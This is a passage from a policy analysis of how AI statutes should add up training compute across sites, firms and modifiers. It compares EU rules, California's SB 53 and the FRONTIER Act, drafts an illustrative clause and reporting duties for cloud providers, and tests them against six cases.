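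### Supervising firms or activities

Financial regulators have also argued for years over whether to supervise particular institutions or the risky activities they engage in. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating AI companies as entities draws on bank supervision, but that question is unsettled for nonbank financial companies.

The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, and let it place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company could threaten the financial system. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the secretary, must agree. The council designated three insurers (AIG, Prudential and MetLife) and the lender GE Capital in 2013 and 2014. A court struck down MetLife's designation in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three.

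The Financial Stability Oversight Council has changed its guidance repeatedly under the same statute. In 2019 it decided to deal with risky activities first and to designate companies only if that failed. Its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) dropped this order so that the council could respond to a threat whatever its source. In March 2026 the council proposed restoring it. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the council would designate a company only if a risk "cannot be, or is not, adequately addressed" through rules on activities. It would also have to weigh the costs against the benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into serious trouble. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) notes that both requirements are consistent with the MetLife ruling.

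The council argues that rules on an activity cover everyone who engages in it, while designating one company can distort competition because its rivals can keep doing the same thing without the added cost. It also argues that existing regulators know their own markets better than it does. The Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of the fund industry. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), three advocacy groups object that the proposal would make risky firms harder to designate.

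The critics have a point about timing, because distress at a large company can spread within days, while the proposed process starts with monitoring, consultation and requests to other agencies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July 15, 2026 meeting describes members as still working on the proposal. The council's votes on September 29 concerned its budget and minutes, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). The 2023 guidance applies until the council replaces it.

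For AI, the training run corresponds to the activity and the developer to the institution. The argument about competition carries over well, since a rule on runs above a threshold treats new and established laboratories alike. The argument about existing regulators does not carry over, because an activities-first approach assumes that some agency already has authority over the activity. The 2019 guidance itself gave activities outside every regulator's authority as an example of when to designate a company. Few agencies have authority over frontier training, so legislators would have to create that authority before relying on this approach.

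The council can still designate companies, but its use of that power has depended on who was in office. An AI law that relied entirely on an agency's willingness to name companies could have the same problem, which is a reason to write at least one automatic trigger into the statute.

### Who counts the money and who counts the compute

All of these rules depend on someone other than the regulated person to keep count. Banks count their customers' cash, and brokers report large positions to the CFTC every day, which lets it add up a trader's contracts across several brokers. Banks must also report suspicious transactions, usually those of $5,000 or more, including deposits that a customer appears to have split on purpose. This reporting duty helps with the gap in Ratzlaf's case, because a teller can report a pattern even if no single deposit reaches $10,000.

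Most training compute has no equivalent of the bank that tracks and reports large transactions. US cloud companies meter how long customers use their chips so they can bill for it, but they have no general duty to report large training runs. A chip-hour is also a less exact unit than a dollar. Developers with their own datacenters, which include some of the largest, have no intermediary at all.

A legislature can already borrow the financial definitions. Rules on common control, independent affiliates and avoidance devices work with any method of counting, including a developer's own records, but they are harder to enforce without an outside count. The government caught splitting like Ratzlaf's because banks and casinos had a duty to keep records and ask questions. Until cloud companies have a similar duty, a regulator who suspects that a developer has split a run will depend mostly on internal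 documents and employees who come forward.

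## Write the aggregation rule and test it on cases

Even with complete records from every cloud company, a regulator would need an aggregation rule to determine which operations to add together before comparing the total with a threshold. Developers can stay below the threshold by dividing their work if the rule combines too little, but a rule that combines too much can make people who contributed little to a model responsible for all of it.

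### Seven choices for the drafter

A drafter can usually choose between a bright line, such as a number, and a flexible standard, such as "significant change." A bright line gives the same result whoever applies it, while a flexible standard leaves a regulator or court to judge the facts.

| Question | Bright line | Flexible standard |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule add up? | Operations that changed the weights | All compute that contributed to the model's abilities |
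| Across which parties? | Companies with a common owner | Anyone who works together on the model |
| Over what period? | The model's whole history, or a fixed number of months | As long as the earlier work is substantially related |
| What joins the parts? | A network link above a set speed, or shared weights | Membership in one project |
| Who must report? | A party that the statute identifies | Whoever has the most influence over the project |
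| Who has to prove a connection? | Always the regulator, or always the developer | Whichever side the evidence so far points against |
| Does purpose matter? | No | Yes, if the developer divided the work to avoid a duty |

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that vague definitions lead some companies to comply when they don't have to and others to break the law without meaning to. Clear thresholds avoid this but go out of date. California's SB 1047 tried both approaches in 2024. The version the state senate passed in May covered models above 10^26 operations, and also models with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. The second test would have kept up with more efficient training, but a developer near the threshold would have had to guess how a court would read it. The final version dropped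 that test and added the condition that a model cost more than $100 million, a figure that only a new statute could have changed.

A legislature can get some of both advantages by putting a general principle in the statute and letting an agency publish the details. The European Commission takes this approach to deciding which compute to count. Its general principle is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it settles common cases with a list of exclusions that it may revise.

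However, the Commission uses that broad count only to decide whether a model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. The two counts can differ widely in reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-2, about 80 percent of the computation went to generating attempts, so the broad count would be about five times the narrow one. A modification could therefore use less than a third of the original model's compute under one count and more than a third under the other. A new law should use the broad count throughout.

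Common ownership works well as a bright line for deciding which companies to combine, because companies know who owns them. But it misses independent parties who train a model together, so a rule also needs a standard for them. That standard should require an agreement about the training itself. Otherwise it could cover a company that merely publishes a dataset or answers a competitor's technical questions.

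The count for a model should have no time limit, since old training still shapes the weights. Cloud providers can't keep detailed records forever, though. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that a developer will want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. Providers could keep records for two or three years, while developers keep the running total for as long as anyone uses the weights.

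Whether two periods of training changed the same weights is a better link between them than network speed or belonging to "one project", because records can usually show it. A test of network speed is easy to apply, but it measures the wrong thing now that developers can train over slow connections. "One project" is closer to the right idea, but companies can define their projects as they like.

The reporting party should be easy to identify before training starts, which favors a clear rule, such as making whoever approves the training plan responsible for reporting. Under a test of influence, every participant could claim that someone else was responsible.

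The burden of proof should depend on what is in dispute. Once a model passes the EU threshold, the Commission expects the provider to produce evidence that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards to make that case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Placing the burden on the provider is reasonable when it calculated the total itself and knows the model best. It would be unreasonable to presume that all of a company's projects are connected, because a company with 50 models would have to disprove a connection for 1,225 pairs. The regulator should first have to show that two projects shared something, and the developer can then explain what does not count.

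A developer's purpose in dividing its training belongs in a backup provision, like the one in US merger law, because most developers who divide their training do so for ordinary reasons.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an original illustration, not the text of any law or bill. It borrows California's threshold and the EU's one-third test.

> (1) A model's training compute includes every operation that trained its weights or generated nonpublic data for that training, whoever performed it, wherever and whenever. (2) A person who decides to train a model must comply with this Act if the model's training compute will exceed 10^26 operations. If someone else has complied for an earlier version, this duty arises only when all training since then exceeds one-third of that version's total. (3) Affiliates count as one person, as do others who train a model under a common plan.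 They must name one of themselves to comply for all. (4) A person who adds fewer than 10^24 operations in total has no duty under this section, but those operations still count. (5) If the regulator shows that two projects shared weights or nonpublic training data, the developer must show which operations do not count. A developer may rely on an earlier developer's figures unless it has reason to doubt them. (6) The regulator may disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid this section.

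"Trained its weights" means that compute is added up for each model, so two unrelated models in one building are counted separately. It also excludes the compute used to train a teacher model whose outputs a student learns from, although the compute used to generate those outputs counts if they are not public. The clause therefore misses some powerful distilled models, and a law would need another way to cover them, such as the EU's power to designate a model.

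The phrase "whoever performed it, wherever and whenever" means that work done by different companies, at different sites and in different years counts toward one total. It is the broadest phrase in the clause, but the later subsections keep it from imposing duties on everyone involved.

"Decides to train" means approving the data, model size and compute. It covers a client that commissions a model, but not a cloud provider or a volunteer who only supplies chips. "Will exceed" makes the duty begin when the developer plans the run.

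The one-third test applies only once a model has a responsible developer who has complied. It counts all training since then, so several companies cannot each stay below a third indefinitely. Before anyone has complied, the first person to plan training above the threshold owes the full duties.

"Under a common plan" covers a pool or consortium whose members agreed on what to train. The members who approved the plan choose a lead party, so a regulator doesn't receive a dozen reports on one model.

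Performing the minimum of 10^24 operations costs roughly $700,000. The phrase "in total" prevents a person from treating each month's work as a separate addition, and "still count" keeps small contributions in the model's total. If a tiny modification takes a model past the threshold, the next person who makes a larger one has to comply.

Subsection 5 divides the burden of proof. It also protects a company that receives a wrong figure from an earlier developer, unless the company ignores an obvious error, such as a total far too small for the model's size.

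"Main purpose" is narrower than "a purpose," so a developer that chose two sites to get enough electricity would not lose its case just because one email also mentioned a reporting threshold.

### Six cases

The cases below use simplified facts, and the EU results assume that the model reaches the EU market.

1. One firm trains a model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations, divided equally among four sites.
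2. A developer publishes a model after 9 × 10^25 operations. Three unrelated companies train it further in turn, and each adds 2 × 10^25.
3. Two subsidiaries of one parent each spend $600 million on AI over 36 months, and the whole group earns $200 million a year. Subsidiary A trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Subsidiary B trains a separate model with 5 × 10^25.
4. Four universities train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on rented chips, at a cost of about $84 million. One of them leads the project and signs the cloud contract.
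5. A coordinator publishes a training plan on the internet, and 100 contributors each perform 2 × 10^24 operations.
6. A startup downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^23, which costs about $350,000.

| Case | EU rules | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sites | The firm | The firm | The firm | The firm |
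| Chain of modifiers | The original developer only | Probably nobody | Arguably all three modifiers | The first and third modifiers |
| Two affiliates | Both | A, with lighter duties | A, with heavier duties if B counts as an affiliate | A |
| University consortium | Usually the lead university | The lead university, often with heavier duties | The lead university, with lighter duties | The lead university |
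| Pooled network | Usually the coordinator | Probably nobody | The coordinator | The coordinator |
| Startup | The original developer only | The original developer, probably not the startup | The original developer and arguably the startup | The original developer only |

All four rules handle the first case correctly because they count operations per model and ignore location.

SB 53 has trouble with both the chain and the pool because its test is how much computing power each person used, and nobody in either case used enough alone. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, drops that condition. An entity qualifies if it trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model with enough computing power. That describes the pool's coordinator fairly well, even if the coordinator owns no chips.

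But the same change makes the startup's position worse. If the original run counts toward the fine-tuned model's total, the startup has trained a frontier model for $350,000. The startup could argue that the bill counts only work by "the developer," and that it did not perform the original run. If it lost that argument, it would have to meet the duties of the bill's lowest tier or face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

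Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and spares startups by tying coverage to large AI investments. That is true of the two higher tiers, but the lowest has no spending test. The sponsors can still add a minimum like the one in subsection 4, since LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill had not moved past committee by September.

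The $600 million figures matter only under the FRONTIER Act. Together the subsidiaries have spent $1.2 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold for a large frontier developer, and the group's revenue is well above $50 million. The result depends on whether the bill's odd definition of an affiliate covers the subsidiaries. SB 53 does not count spending, so the group does not have to publish a safety framework even though it has invested more than a billion dollars in AI.

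A regulator also has to know that the subsidiaries are related. The FRONTIER Act would make a privately held large frontier developer disclose everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. But if subsidiary A believed it was below the threshold for a large developer, it would not file, and the regulator might never learn about the parent. Every frontier developer should disclose its owners, which takes little work.

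The EU also covers subsidiary B, although B's model used only a tenth of the compute of Grok 4. B can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission then considers test results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and it expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. Some models that no longer need to be covered can therefore drop out of coverage despite a low threshold, but B has to make the argument.

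California's treatment of the universities is harder to defend. SB 53 counts revenue from any source and has no academic exemption, so a university with $2 billion in tuition, grants and hospital fees is a "large" developer even if its AI budget is small. New York's exemption for academic research is too broad, because published weights are equally dangerous whoever trained them. A better rule would exempt academic projects from corporate duties, such as a companywide framework, but still require them to test a model before releasing it.

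Under the illustrative clause, a network in which nobody approves a plan would have no duty-holder. The clause can also impose excessive duties on a modifier whose starting model came from a foreign developer that never complied. If the startup had added 2 × 10^24 operations to such a model, it would owe the full duties for a model that took 100 times as much compute as its own contribution. The regulator could avoid this by assessing the original model once for all its users and limiting the startup's duties to its own changes.

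### The cost of combining too much

A gap in a rule can leave a dangerous model untested. An overly broad rule does less dramatic harm but can affect many more people. If people modified a covered model as often as they have modified Meta's Llama, a rule that counted inherited compute and had no minimum could produce tens of thousands of reports about nearly identical models, and the few important reports would be hard to find.

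Broad rules can also make people responsible for work they don't control. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on Substack, raised the concern that California would hold an original developer responsible for changes made by strangers. It proposed adding a sentence to say that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties for the original developer. Without this exemption, a developer has a reason to stop publishing weights. The exemption fits well with a lineage count, which needs the original developer's figures but not its continuing supervision.

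A rule that combines too many companies can also discourage useful cooperation. If joining a consortium exposed each university to the full penalty, universities might leave large training projects to private companies. If sister companies had to combine every project, they might stop sharing safety research so that they could claim to be separate. Subsection 5 therefore refers to weights and training data, not to every kind of technical help.

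A drafter can limit these problems by counting broadly but assigning duties to only some developers. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. Its distillation clause applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). That threshold was probably too high to cover a new laboratory with one dangerous model, but it kept a broad definition of the model from reaching every student project.

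### Duties that help a regulator find the parts

An aggregation rule depends on good records, and several proposals would have cloud providers keep them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government require providers to know who their largest AI customers are, an idea Microsoft had already proposed. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds duties to keep records, verify customers' activities and help enforce the rules. It argues that providers can estimate how much computing a job used, and judge whether it was training, largely from nonconfidential information they already have.

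Seferis and Fist apply these ideas to splitting by proposing that each provider verify its customers' identities, record the equipment and time that large jobs use, and report those jobs to a central body. Related jobs would then count together, even if they ran on different providers' machines. Customers might also have to declare each job's purpose. Providers would not collect code or training data, and they could report customer identifiers instead of legal names. To work, the identifiers would have to be consistent across providers and show which customers have a common parent.

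Seferis and Fist suggest starting at about 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that the central body sees the parts of a divided run. They would accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, and they expect the burden to be modest because few companies can afford frontier training. That may be an underestimate, since many companies with no frontier ambitions can spend $700,000 on computing, and each might have several large jobs. The first step should therefore be a short declaration, followed by an inspection only if the declaration conflicts with other records or the combined total approaches the legal threshold.

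The argument that detection is probably feasible depends partly on whether providers can recognize when separate jobs work together. Training methods that need little communication make their ability to do so less certain. Providers should report a customer's total use even when they see no connection between its jobs, and leave the customer to explain the total.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more demanding duty called compute accounting. Datacenter operators would keep a registry of their workloads and show that enough of their chips' time went to work other than a large training run. To check an entry, a datacenter that both sides trust could repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. This suits a treaty between rivals, who cannot rely on each other's reports. It would usually be excessive for a domestic law, because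 repeating the work requires access to confidential code and data, but a regulator could reserve it for serious disputes.

Export law may require customer checks before AI law does. Carnegie Endowment (2026) analyzed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress in May that would extend export controls to remote use of chips. If the Commerce Department issued rules under it, cloud providers would have to verify that buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a license. These checks would help identify customers, but applying an aggregation rule also requires knowing how much compute each customer used, including customers in the United States.

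### Signs that a rule is failing

Regulators can look for patterns in the reports they receive and in how companies organize their work. Each pattern can have an innocent explanation, so regulators should ask the company about it before imposing a penalty.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Many totals just below the threshold | Developers really did choose smaller runs | Check the records behind close totals, and require a short notice at half the threshold |
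| New affiliates or contractors take over part of the training | Tax, financing or a joint venture | Apply the affiliate clause to compute, and make duties follow the weights |
| Repeated disputes over what counts as one run | A new training method that the rule did not anticipate | Publish anonymized rulings and update the list of what counts |
| Many reports on models far behind the frontier | Computing has become cheaper | Raise the threshold, or exempt models that pass a basic test |
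| Companies avoid open-weight models or ask for rulings on small changes | Better models have become available elsewhere | Raise the minimum for modifiers, and assess popular original models centrally |
| A dangerous model falls outside the rule | One developer found an unusually efficient method | Designate the model, then decide whether the definition needs to change |

Totals just below a threshold are worth checking because compute thresholds depend entirely on developers' own reports, as the forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* points out. The EU's 30 percent error margin gives a range to check, from about 7.7 × 10^24 operations up to the threshold. The Commission already expects providers to document their assumptions, so it could request that documentation from every provider in this range without accusing anyone of cheating.

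New affiliates are more suspicious if they receive staff, chips and weights from a company that was about to cross a threshold. The FRONTIER Act helps here by requiring a large frontier developer to update its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. The update should also name the recipient and give the model's total compute. Otherwise a regulator would know that a model had changed owners but not whether the new owner was about to take it past a threshold.

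If disputes over what counts as one run keep involving the same phrase, that phrase is probably poorly drafted. An agency that settles these disputes privately may treat similar companies differently without noticing. Publishing the rulings prevents this, and they can leave out the developer's name and technical secrets. If most disputes concern one kind of computation, such as generating synthetic data, the agency should write a rule for it instead of deciding each case separately.

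Corrections to the rule also have to arrive in time. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes SB 53 as designed to evolve, but the yearly updates are only recommendations to the legislature. Under the FRONTIER Act, an agency could raise the threshold itself, but it would have to publish the change at least 180 days before applying it. With reviews two years apart, a correction could take two and a half years. Frontier training compute would grow about 56-fold in that time if it kept growing fivefold a year. An annual review would be safer. The agency could also test each proposed change on cases like the six above, because wording that covers the pool's coordinator can also cover the startup.
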